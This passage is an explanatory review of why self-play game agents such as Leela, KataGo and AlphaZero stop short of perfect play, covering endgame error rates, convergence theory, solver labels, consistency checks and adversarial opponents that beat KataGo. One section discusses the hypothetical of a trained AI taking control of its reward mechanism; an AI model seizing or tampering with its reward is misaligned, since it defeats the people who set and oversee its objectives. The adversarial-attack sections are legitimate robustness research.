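The largest network seems to have learned the openings and then forgotten them. Its error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose towards the end of training, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest this happens because the result of a late position hardly changes during training, whereas the result of an opening changes as the agent improves. A large network may fit the stable results and fail to relearn the changing ones.

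They did not test this explanation directly, and removing the late positions from training did not solve the problem. Checkers agents also got worse beyond a certain size, but the link to late positions is less clear in their case.

The Oware errors measure how far the network's predictions are from the results of self-play games, not from the true values. Some of the error in the openings could therefore come from games that are hard to predict because both players make mistakes. Checking the predictions against Romein and Bal's solution of awari could show whether it does, provided the rules match.

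### What remains after search

With 400 simulations per move, all of Leela's mistakes in queen against rook came at high decision depths. Search corrected every mistake at shallow depths, even where the network played badly by itself. Haque also found that the error rate no longer depended on how many positions the tablebase has at each depth.

This fits the results from Connect Four. The networks' value estimates were least accurate in rare, late positions, but AlphaZero.jl's agent with search made most of its mistakes in openings and long-term decisions, where search is less able to correct a bad estimate. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern in rectangular Chomp, where their agent played consistently well only once most of the board was gone.

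Beyond the shallow positions, depth is a poor guide to difficulty. In KQRkq, the error rate tended to rise with depth, but not steadily, and larger searches removed mistakes at every depth. The individual positions that Haque followed don't line up by depth either:

| Ending | Decision depth | Simulations before Leela settled on a winning move |
|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 5 | a few |
| Queen against queen | 23 | between 400 and 800 |
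| Pawn against pawn | 33 | about 2,700 |
| Queen and rook against queen | 43 | about 80,000 |
| Rook against pawn | 59 | about 12,000 |
| Queen and rook against queen | 131 | none, since the network already preferred one |

Haque chose these positions as interesting cases, so they can't establish a trend. They do show that a win 131 single moves away can be easy to keep, while one only 43 single moves away can be very hard to keep.

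One reason is that the search only has to reach a position that the network evaluates as won, rather than mate itself. In the pawn ending, mate was 33 single moves away, but the network gave a winning evaluation as soon as the search reached the queen check 15 single moves ahead. A deep position can also be easy, for example when the only wrong move gives away the queen.

A measure for each move might work better than one for the whole position. *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes this approach in a study of human players. The study counts a winning or losing move as more complex the further away mate is. People were less likely to choose a winning move if it was complex, and more likely to choose a losing move if it was complex. Applied to Leela, the same measure would separate positions where the win takes many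 moves from those where a wrong move takes many moves to punish, which Haque's decision depth combines.

### When the last pawn is under attack

Sadmine and colleagues examined eight endings in which White has one or two pieces besides the king and Black has a single pawn. White can often win by capturing the pawn, so they compared won positions in which the pawn was under attack with those in which it was safe.

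They report what share of the correct moves and of the mistakes came with the pawn under attack. Combining these shares with the number of positions gives the error rates without search:

| Ending | Leela, pawn attacked | Leela, pawn safe | Stockfish, pawn attacked | Stockfish, pawn safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkp | 0.51% | 1.03% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| KQBkp | 0.89% | 1.43% | 0.37% | 0.43% |
| KQNkp | 0.81% | 1.26% | 0.52% | 0.71% |
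| KQRkp | 1.01% | 1.32% | 0.39% | 0.08% |
| KRkp | 0.14% | 1.59% | 1.24% | 4.48% |
| KRBkp | 0.60% | 1.78% | 0.54% | 1.18% |
| KRNkp | 0.65% | 2.41% | 0.67% | 1.95% |
| KBNkp | 2.08% | 3.88% | 4.57% | 4.24% |

In all eight endings, Leela made fewer mistakes when the pawn was under attack. The difference was largest in rook against pawn (KRkp), where mistakes were 11 times as likely when the pawn was safe.

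In KQRkp, Leela was less likely to make a mistake when the pawn was under attack. Sadmine and colleagues thought it strange that so many mistakes happened with the pawn under attack in this and other endgames where White had a queen and another piece. In KQRkp, this was true of 51 percent of Leela's mistakes, but also of 58 percent of the positions it played correctly.

The exception is Stockfish in KQRkp, which erred five times as often when the pawn was under attack. One possible reason is stalemate. A queen and rook together can easily take away all the king's squares, so if White takes the pawn, Black may have no legal move and the game is drawn. The researchers did not examine this, and the rating limit they set for both engines may have caused some of the mistakes.

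An attack on the pawn may matter mainly because it gives White more ways to win. If most moves win, including capturing the pawn, even a careless player will usually choose a winning one.

### Wins, draws and the less common result

Leela's raw policy spoiled wins more often than draws in some four-piece endings and draws more often than wins in others. In queen against rook, Haque, Wei and Müller found that it erred in 2.01 percent of draws and 0.15 percent of wins. In the five-piece ending of queen and rook against queen (KQRkq), Haque found that it erred in 5.19 percent of draws and 1.14 percent of wins.

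The endings can be clearly ranked by the share of their decision positions that are draws. Haque gives the number of draws for KQRkq. For the other endings, the share can be calculated from the two error rates and the total number of mistakes.

| Ending | Draws among decision positions | Errors in wins | Errors in draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRkr | 68% | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| KQkq | 55% | 0.30% | 0.03% |
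| KPkp | 32% | 0.44% | 0.45% |
| KQRkq | 18% | 1.14% | 5.19% |
| KPkq | 14% | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| KQkr | 5% | 0.15% | 2.01% |

Because of the slips in the published rates, the table reads those for KPkq as fractions, not percentages, and leaves out KPkr.

In every row, the less common result has the higher error rate, though the difference in KPkp is tiny. In KQkr, draws make up about 5 percent of decision positions but account for 43 percent of the mistakes. In KQRkq, they make up 18 percent of positions and half of the mistakes.

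Search increased this imbalance. With 1,600 simulations, about two-thirds of the remaining mistakes in KQRkq were in drawn positions. In KQkq, draws had been easier for the raw policy, but all six of Leela's mistakes with 1,600 simulations were in drawn positions.

The pattern is weaker in the data from Sadmine and colleagues. Leela erred more often on the less common result in only seven of their 13 four- and five-piece endings. The clearest cases are again the endings with very few draws. In KQkr, Leela misplayed 4.6 percent of draws and 0.8 percent of wins. In KQRkp, where only 3 percent of positions are draws, it misplayed 3.4 percent of draws and 1.1 percent of wins.

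Five of the six exceptions may arise only because the researchers also counted drawn positions in which no move loses. That can't explain the sixth, KRkr. Wins are the less common result there, yet Leela erred in 0.39 percent of draws and 0.23 percent of wins, the opposite of what Haque found.

If rare results are harder, it could be because Leela saw few of them in training or because the positions themselves are hard. Stockfish's results in KQkr make the second explanation more likely. Stockfish also had trouble there, misplaying 9.6 percent of draws and 1.0 percent of wins, although its network learned to predict the scores of an evaluation function instead of learning from self-play as Leela did. However, Stockfish's training positions may also have included few such draws.

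Mistakes are likely to be more common in positions whose result is rare for that endgame, because fewer moves are likely to preserve the result. In queen against rook (KQkr), one side is winning in about 96 percent of all positions, so a player who has a draw and moves carelessly will probably reach a position that is no longer drawn, and often one that is lost. In rook against rook, 70 percent of all positions are draws, so a careless move from a won position will probably give up the win.

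### How many of the moves are bad

Anderson and colleagues found that the best single predictor of human mistakes is a position's *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are mistakes. They used a tablebase to calculate it for 24.6 million positions from amateur games played online and 880,000 from tournament games between top players, all with at most six pieces.

A short formula roughly describes how often people err:

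error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here β is the blunder potential, and c is how many times more likely the player is to choose a given correct move than a given mistake. A player who moves at random has c = 1. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the available moves are mistakes, the formula gives an error rate of about 6 percent for the amateurs and 1 percent for the top players. When nine in ten are mistakes, the rates rise to about 38 and 8 percent.

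The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell whether a player had made a mistake, using equal numbers of good and bad decisions from the amateur games, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The classifier was right 73 percent of the time when given only the blunder potential, 55 percent when given only the players' ratings, and 53 percent when given only the time left on the clock. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, made mistakes more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.3.

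Anderson and colleagues found that the error rate rose with the player's rating in some of the most common positions. These were won positions in which a mistake could bring no later advantage, and they don't explain why stronger players made more of them.

When only one move was correct, people were also more likely to go wrong if many of the opponent's replies would have failed to punish the mistake. A mistake is harder to recognise when only a precise reply punishes it. Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over the opponent's replies, could have the same weakness.

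Nobody appears to have published such a test on Leela or any other self-play agent. It would need little new computation, because Haque's database already lists the winning, drawing and losing moves in every position, and the engine's choices are known from the earlier experiment. Researchers would only have to group the mistakes by blunder potential.

The result could change how people interpret the other patterns. Suppose, using invented shares, that 40 percent of the moves are mistakes in a typical won KQkr position and 90 percent in a typical drawn one. With c = 435, the formula then gives error rates of 0.15 percent for wins and 2.03 percent for draws, almost exactly what Haque measured. The network would then distinguish right moves from wrong ones equally well in both kinds of position, and draws would be harder only because a larger share of the available moves are mistakes.

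If Leela still made more mistakes in rare positions than in common ones with the same blunder potential, lack of practice would be a more likely cause. Blunder potential can't explain every mistake, since Zhou and Riis's agents struggled with Nim largely because of its parity rule. A full test would compare positions with the same share of bad moves and similar depth, and count how often each kind of position occurred in the training games.

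## Why does self-play training stop short of perfect play, and what narrows the gap?

Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods reach perfect play. The proofs assume that the agent visits every position infinitely often, stores a separate value for each one, and improves its play at every step. A neural network trained by self-play meets none of these conditions in a game as large as Connect Four. Its training data also contains many misleading results, because a player in a lost position wins whenever the opponent fails to take advantage.

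### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The simplest guarantee is for value iteration, which keeps a table with one value for every position. In each sweep, the program replaces every value with the best one the player can reach in a single move:

V_new(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) − V_old(s′)]

Here s′ is the position after move a, and R is the reward, which is zero until the game ends. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* explains that if a game can last at most h moves, h sweeps give the true value of every position. The first sweep corrects positions where the next move must end the game, the second corrects those where the game must end within two moves, and so on. Solving Connect Four this way would take 42 sweeps through 4.53 trillion positions and would be a slower form of Böck's backward pass.

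Q-learning avoids the sweeps by learning from individual moves as the agent plays. It stores a value Q(s, a) for every move in every position and adjusts it a little each time the agent plays that move:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the conditions under which these values are certain to converge to the true ones. The number of positions must be finite, the rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every move in every position infinitely often. The learning rates for each move must also add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls, while their squares add up to a finite number, so that random errors die out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both requirements. This formula is for a single player, but *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based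 Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that a version for two opponents also converges.

Other theorems concern how the agent chooses moves rather than a table of values. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines an improvement step as a change that makes the expected result no worse from any position and better from at least one. If the agent knows exactly how well it would do after each move, switching to the best move in every position is such a step. There are finitely many ways to choose one move per position, so against a fixed opponent these steps must eventually lead to the best possible play.

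In self-play the opponent changes too, and training can cycle through the same strategies without getting closer to perfect play. Suppose White can open with A or B, and Black has one drawing and one losing reply to each. If White always plays A, Black learns to draw against A, but its reply to B doesn't affect its results and may be the losing one. If it is, White can switch to B and win. Black then learns to draw against B but may forget the right reply to A, which no longer occurs, so White switches back.

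*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) confirms that training each player against the other's latest version can fail in this way even in games without hidden information. The process reaches perfect play if each new version responds correctly in every position, including those its current opponent never allows.

### The conditions that a network breaks

Self-play visits very few of a game's possible positions. Each of Kong and colleagues' Connect Four agents trained on 14,000 games, which contain at most 588,000 positions, or about one in every 7.7 million possible. Longer training helps less than it might because the games resemble one another. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and chooses moves at random only at the beginning. After that, it always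 plays the move with the most visits in its search. In their Connect Four runs, the random phase lasted ten moves, and the variety of positions stopped growing as fast after the tenth.

A network also uses the same parameters for every position instead of a separate entry for each, so correcting one estimate changes others. Sharing parameters lets the network play positions it has never seen, but it removes the guarantee of reaching optimal play. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns from the moves the agent actually plays, reaches optimal play if it uses a table and its random moves become rarer at the right pace. Even for a simple weighted sum of features in place of the table, *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves only that the estimates end up inside a bounded region, which can be very large.

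AlphaZero's improvement steps are not exact either. Its search improves on the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that improvement is not guaranteed when the search budget is small. A variant called Gumbel AlphaZero addresses this problem. As *MiniZero* (2023) describes it, the search randomly samples a few candidate moves, weighted towards those the policy favours, and divides its simulations into phases that concentrate on the better candidates. The policy then learns from the moves' estimated values instead of their visit counts. But if those estimates are wrong, the new policy can still be worse than the old one.

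Oren and colleagues try to account for such errors by giving uncertain estimates less weight. They multiply each move's estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error and τ² is the variance they expect among the true advantages. If the two variances are equal, the estimated advantage is halved. The change improved Gumbel AlphaZero's performance in 9×9 Go and chess. However, the method assumes that errors are independent and average zero. In the endings where search led Leela to the wrong move, the network's evaluations of many related positions were wrong in the same direction.

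It was long an open question whether a method like AlphaZero's converges, even setting aside its neural network. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes AlphaZero as a method that evaluates its current play from the results of sample games, then improves it by looking ahead. The paper proves that such a method converges if it looks far enough ahead.

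The theorem that most resembles AlphaZero's full training loop comes from Shah and colleagues. It has three conditions:

- Search must reduce the expected error in any position by a fixed factor.
- The agent must visit a representative set of positions in a finite expected time.
- A model trained on that set must be almost as accurate everywhere else, with an error at most a constant multiple of the error in the training data.

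If all three hold, the largest error in any position is expected to be at most C · ρ^L after L rounds, where C is the initial error and ρ is below 1. The search has to remove more error than the model adds. In the paper's worked example, the model predicts a position's value from the nearest positions in its training data, which can multiply the error by four. To halve the error in each round, the search must cut it to an eighth.

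The number of steps can still be very large. The theorem covers games whose positions vary continuously in d dimensions, and the worked example takes about 1/ε^(d+4) steps to reach an error of ε. With ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies the number of steps by about 16,000. In the worst case, no method can reduce that factor below about 4,000.

The example also relies on neighbouring positions having similar values, but in Connect Four a single disc can change the winner. Even in tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues' network was badly wrong about some of the positions it had rarely visited.

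### When nobody punishes a mistake

AlphaZero labels every position in a training game with the final result, so a mistake late in the game can give false labels to all the positions before it. The printed Connect Four game contains five mistakes, and the first player wins. If it were a training game, only 18 of its 39 positions would get the right label. Another 12 would get the opposite of the true value, and 9 drawn positions would be labeled as won or lost.

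In the 60 test games that Kong and colleagues checked, players went on to win from 14.4 percent of the positions that were lost for them under perfect play. The full share of false labels may well be different, because this count leaves out lost positions that ended in a draw and won or drawn positions with a wrong label. The count also comes from fully trained agents, and games from earlier in training probably contained more mistakes.

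Playing more games does not remove this error. Suppose a position is lost, but the refutation is so hard to find that the player who should lose wins 60 percent of the training games from it and loses the rest. A network that predicts those results perfectly will value the position at 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for that player, although its true value is −1. The search then steers towards the position, and the policy learns to do the same. The next games use a network that gives a high value to the move leading there, so the mistake can persist as long as neither side finds the refutation and follows it up correctly.

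Random moves can break this circle, because one of them may eventually be the refutation. But they also lower the quality of the games, which makes the results less reliable as labels. Trudeau and Bowling describe this as a trade-off in AlphaZero's design and say it is why the random phase is so short. They also point out that a 40-move game gives the policy 40 search results to learn from, but provides only one independent result for the value estimate.

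### Training with a solver's help

Kong and colleagues tested whether better labels would help. After each round of self-play, they looked up the solver's best moves in the positions that had occurred, and added a third term to the training error:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ · L_aux

The extra term is small when the network gives the solver's moves a high probability. The search did not change, and the value estimate was still trained on game results.

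| | Without solver labels | With solver labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Connect Four** | | |
| Correct moves in self-play | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Correct moves in random positions | 58.9% (33 of 56) | 76.8% (43 of 56) |
| Games without an error | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Lost positions later won | 14.4% | 17.4% |
| **Chomp, 9×10** | | |
| Correct moves in self-play | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Correct moves in random positions | 50.0% (17 of 34) | 100% (34 of 34) |
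| Games without an error | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Lost positions later won | 3.1% | 14.0% |
| **Chomp, 10×11** | | |
| Correct moves in self-play | 47.4% | 100% |
| Correct moves in random positions | 40.0% (14 of 35) | 82.9% (29 of 35) |
| Games without an error | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Lost positions later won | 4.3% | 0% |

In Connect Four, the labels delayed the first error from about the second move to the sixth, on average. These figures use the strict standard, so some of the remaining errors are moves that only win more slowly or lose faster. The gains were much larger in Chomp, where any winning move counts as correct.

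Playing perfect games on the 10×11 board is easier than it looks. The first player started every game with the only winning move and then kept the win, so the second player had only losing moves and could not make a mistake. The agent had to choose correctly 793 times. Those choices all came in positions that follow from good play, which may be why it did worse in random ones.

On the 9×10 board, the share of lost positions later won rose from 3.1 to 14.0 percent, although the agent made far fewer mistakes. The timing of the mistakes probably explains this. A lost position gets a false label if the player facing it goes on to win, so an agent that plays well until one late mistake can produce more false labels than one that goes wrong at once. In the 26 imperfect games, the first mistake came on average at the first player's seventh move, after the second player had faced about six lost positions.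 That makes about 156 positions in all, and Kong and colleagues counted 149.

These false labels may be one reason the Connect Four agent remained imperfect. The solver corrected only the policy, so the search still relied on value estimates trained on unreliable game results. Kong and colleagues did not test training the value estimate on solver values, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate the cause. Leela's tablebase corrections, by contrast, replaced game results with exact ones.

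Solver labels are useful for identifying what limits training, but they can't help in positions that no solver covers. Anyone with a solver for the whole game can also use it to choose the moves.

### Starting self-play from more positions

Trudeau and Bowling's remedy, Go-Exploit, needs no solver. It keeps an archive of positions and starts most training games from a random one instead of from the opening. They tested archives of positions that had occurred in games and of positions that the search had only considered.

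Games that start in the middle are shorter, so the same amount of play produces more results. In Connect Four, AlphaZero finished about 147 games per training step, while Go-Exploit finished more than 323. Shorter games also leave less time for a later mistake to make the label wrong, although Trudeau and Bowling did not measure this effect.

To compare AlphaZero with four versions of Go-Exploit, researchers trained 30 agents with each method and played them against one another. At the end of training, the Go-Exploit versions scored between 59 and 64 percent against AlphaZero in Connect Four and between 64 and 67 percent in 9×9 Go. Go-Exploit also predicted the results of its own games more accurately. In Connect Four, its average squared error was between 0.151 and 0.170, compared with 0.196 for AlphaZero.

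None of these figures measures the distance from perfect play. An agent can predict its own results well even when both sides keep making the same mistake. The experiments used another Monte Carlo tree search as the fixed opponent, although an exact solver for Connect Four was available. Trudeau and Bowling also found that AlphaZero, with different settings, could match Go-Exploit's win rate in Connect Four, but more slowly. Go-Exploit therefore learns faster, but nobody has shown that it makes fewer mistakes by the end of training.

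Grupen and colleagues compared their solver-free method with exact values. The method makes two changes to self-play. The agent chooses some moves directly from its value estimate instead of by search, so that it visits positions whose value it overestimates. For each position, the method also adds a rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy to the training data, choosing the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's.

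In tic-tac-toe, this reduced the average squared error in rarely visited positions from 1.44 to 0.64. In the Connect Four endgames that AlphaZero had misjudged, the error fell from 2.36 to 1.29, which is still worse than calling every position a draw. Part of the Connect Four improvement may come from how the positions were chosen, since a different network would be unlikely to misjudge all the same ones.

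### Learning from the next position instead of the final result

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* goes further by dropping both the tree search and the game's final result from training. Its agent applies the value-iteration formula to positions that occur in self-play, using a network instead of a table of values. The target for each position is the best value the network currently estimates the player can reach in one move.

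AlphaZero and value iteration treat unpunished mistakes differently. Suppose a player makes a losing move, but the opponent misses the refutation and loses. AlphaZero labels the losing move as a success. Value iteration examines all the opponent's replies, including the missed refutation. If the network already evaluates the position after the refutation as won for the opponent, the target marks the original move as bad, regardless of who won the game.

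For the same reason, random moves do less damage to the labels. The agent played at random 30 percent of the time during training. That much randomness in AlphaZero's games would make their final results, which AlphaZero uses as labels, much less reliable.

The network can learn from its own errors and repeat them. This is a risk of the "deadly triad", which combines a network, targets based on its own estimates, and data from a different way of playing. The combination can make the estimates grow without limit, but this did not happen in any of the 20 training runs in Connect Four or the 20 in 7×7 Hex. The paper suggests that errors may partly cancel, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier, but it does not test this.

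The researchers compared the agent with their own AlphaZero at search budgets from 32 to 512 simulations, using the same basic network and the same number of training examples. They measured each agent against exact solvers and plotted the results as curves, without listing the figures:

| Measure | Connect Four | 7×7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the value estimate | lower than every AlphaZero version | lower than every AlphaZero version |
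| Regret per move | close to the best AlphaZero versions | lower than every AlphaZero version |
| Games spoiled against the solver | close to the best AlphaZero versions | lower than every AlphaZero version |
| Points per game against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | −0.09 | +0.38 |
| Network evaluations per move | at most 7, against 512 | at most 49, against 512 |

The Hex match also shows that this AlphaZero was far from perfect play. Each agent had the winning side in half the games. The value-iteration agent's average score of +0.38 means that it won 69 percent of all the games, so at least 19 percent of all the games were wins from a lost position. AlphaZero therefore lost at least 38 percent of the games it should have won, despite running 512 simulations per move. Its network was small and lacked the convolutional layers common in board-game programs, and the games started from 128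 different two-stone openings, so this result doesn't contradict the much better results of Jones's agents on an empty board.

When AlphaZero kept its policy and search but used value estimates from value iteration, it spoiled fewer games against the solver at every search budget, in both Connect Four and Hex, so inaccurate value estimates must have caused some of its mistakes. The experiment doesn't show why they were inaccurate, since the two methods differed in both their labels and the positions they visited.

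Value iteration also gave more accurate estimates on artificial game trees whose values were known by construction, but on deep trees with few moves per position, AlphaZero's search made up for much of the difference.

In Othello and 9×9 Go, where no practical solver was available, the simple agent, which looks only one move ahead, lost more games than it won against MiniZero's published AlphaZero agents, which searched 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when its search used the new value estimates instead of its original ones. Accurate values and selective search seem to complement each other, at least on boards of this size. The researchers have not tried the method on chess or full-size Go.

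### Do trained agents maximise reward?

Convergence theorems also appear in a debate about the aims of AI systems. Reinforcement learning, which includes self-play, trains an agent with a numerical reward, such as +1 for a win. If training converges to the behaviour that earns the most reward, one might expect a sufficiently trained agent to pursue reward itself, even by taking control of the mechanism that delivers it.

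The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not include any thought of reward. For example, an AI that was rewarded for dealing with trash might discover a button that triggers more reward. Training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, not reward, so it would have no obvious motive to press the button.

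Turner also argues that the theorems prove too much. If they applied to people, a person's own learning process could force them to become a drug addict, because drugs are highly rewarding. The theorems require a learner to try everything, but a sensible agent avoids some actions because it can foresee what they would do to it.

Solved games offer unusually good conditions for self-play to converge on perfect play, with fixed rules, an exact reward and as many practice games as the available computing power allows. Yet the trained agents still make mistakes, and one confirmed mistake in any position is enough to show that an agent's play isn't perfect. A convergence theorem that assumes a table of values and unlimited visits to every entry therefore can't establish that a particular trained network plays optimally.

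But we can't infer what an agent aims at from its mistakes. A chess player who blunders may want to win as much as one who doesn't. Search removed nearly all of Leela's mistakes in simple endings, probably without changing its aim. A lack of mistakes is just as hard to interpret, since an agent could play Nim correctly from one starting position because it had memorised a single move.

AlphaZero is also a difficult case for Turner's view, because its search explicitly compares predicted results and favours moves that lead to better ones. The complete program therefore selects moves for their expected reward, whatever the network has learned. The raw policy doesn't run this search, and its moves alone don't show whether the network makes a similar comparison internally.

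Positions where two aims call for different moves are better evidence of which aim a program follows than a count of its mistakes. When several moves won, KataGo often chose one worth fewer points, as one would expect from a program that puts more weight on winning than on the size of the win. Solved board games can't test Turner's button this way, because no legal move in Connect Four or chess changes how the program records the result.

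## What do the error rates say about positions nobody has solved?

Error rates in solved positions don't reliably predict error rates in full games of chess or Go, which could be higher or lower.

Endgame tests could make an agent look worse than it is. Positions with four or five pieces are rare in training games, and a middlegame position often has several adequate moves, so even a player that ranks them imprecisely may preserve the win or draw. But the tests could also make the agent look better than it is, because the consequences of a middlegame move may appear only dozens of moves later, far deeper than the agent searches.

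Extrapolating the error rate from the number of pieces doesn't work either. Without search, Leela's error rate was eight times as high in the five-piece ending as in the four-piece ones. If it kept rising by that factor with each added piece, it would reach 119 percent with seven pieces, which is impossible.

A stronger engine can't determine for certain which moves are errors in unsolved positions, because engines choose good moves but, as Anderson and colleagues note, usually can't guarantee them. Haque and colleagues conclude that openings and middlegames are too complicated for anyone to estimate, in general, how close these programs are to perfect play. Researchers can still prove that an agent makes errors there by finding contradictions in its evaluations or by training an opponent to exploit its weaknesses.

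### Contradictory evaluations in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela on pairs of positions that must have the same game value. Even if nobody knows that value, two very different evaluations can't both be right. They used four checks:

- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value.
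- **Recommended move:** the evaluation should stay about the same after Leela plays the move it considers best.
- **Mirroring:** if White and Black exchange set-ups, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Board transformation:** without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

The researchers used 400,000 positions from a database of chess games for the first three checks. For the last, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns, where both sides had the same four pieces, and recorded the largest difference in score among the rotated and reflected versions of each. Leela searched 400 nodes per position and scored each from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

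| Check | Difference above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0 |

Large contradictions are rare, but they still occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03 percent). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0 because White could now force mate.

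If two evaluations that should be equal differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more. The difference doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether Leela would choose a bad move, since a program can misjudge a position and still rank the right move first. A sharp drop in evaluation after a recommended move suggests a blunder, but the position may already have been lost.

Passing the checks proves very little, because a program that rated every position a draw would never contradict itself. The recommended-move check would probably also have missed Leela's mistake in the rook-against-pawn ending, because Leela's network still rated the position highly after the wrong king move.

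More search reduced the contradictions slowly. Searching eight times as many nodes cut Leela's contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At that rate, a fourfold increase would cut them by a factor of about 2 to 3.5. In the tablebase tests, a fourfold increase from 400 to 1,600 simulations cut Leela's mistakes by a factor of eight in four-piece positions and three in five-piece positions.

Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest contradictions. With 1,600 nodes per position, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of positions, compared with 0.05 percent for random sampling. Random sampling can therefore miss contradictions, but the higher rates don't measure how often Leela's evaluations contradict each other, because the algorithm selected positions for their contradictions. Stockfish also failed each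 type of check in some positions, though its scores aren't directly comparable with Leela's.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent learned only from its own moves. It used an AlphaZero-style search, except that it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's policy instead of its own. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

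The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the corrected version. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. That estimate may have been justified for much of the game, since a better player could still have saved the ring, but KataGo defended it too late.

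The attacker loses even to amateur Go players. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

Search lowered the attacker's win rate, but the attacker still won most games. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

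These results imply a minimum number of games that KataGo lost from a winning position. If draws are impossible and each player took each colour equally often, KataGo started with the winning colour, whichever that is, in 50 of every 100 games. With 4,096 visits it won fewer than three games in 100, so it lost at least 47 of those 50. With ten million visits it won 28 in 100, so it lost at least 22 of the 50.

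### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked newer versions of KataGo and tested two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work by the research institute FAR.AI, adds the result for the December 2023 network with the larger search.

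| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

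In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker, trained with 26 percent as much computation as KataGo, found another variation of the ring. People can hardly tell these variations apart and find them about equally easy to defend against.

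KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks lose to these attacks because they judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large rings. But the transformer lost to the same kind of attack, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause. A network playing itself may never exploit the mistake.

Another attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by exploiting a weakness other than rings. It induced the network to give away two stones needlessly.

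The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Training against any fixed attack took little compute, but no defence published by late 2026 appears to have withstood attackers trained specifically against it.

### What each method can count

Consistency checks and trained opponents reach positions that no solver covers, but they provide less information about each error.

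| Method | What a finding proves | What its rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | a particular move worsened the game value | frequency of mistakes in the tested positions |
| Consistency check | at least one of two evaluations is wrong | minimum frequency of evaluation errors in the tested positions |
| Trained opponent | the agent spoiled some winning positions | how often this opponent succeeds |

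Trained opponents produce by far the highest failure rates, because they steer nearly every game towards a known weakness. The rates depend as much on the attacker as on the agent. KataGo's May 2024 network lost more often at 65,536 visits than its December 2023 network, but the two networks faced different attackers, so the figures don't show that KataGo got worse. They also don't show how often it would fail against an ordinary opponent.

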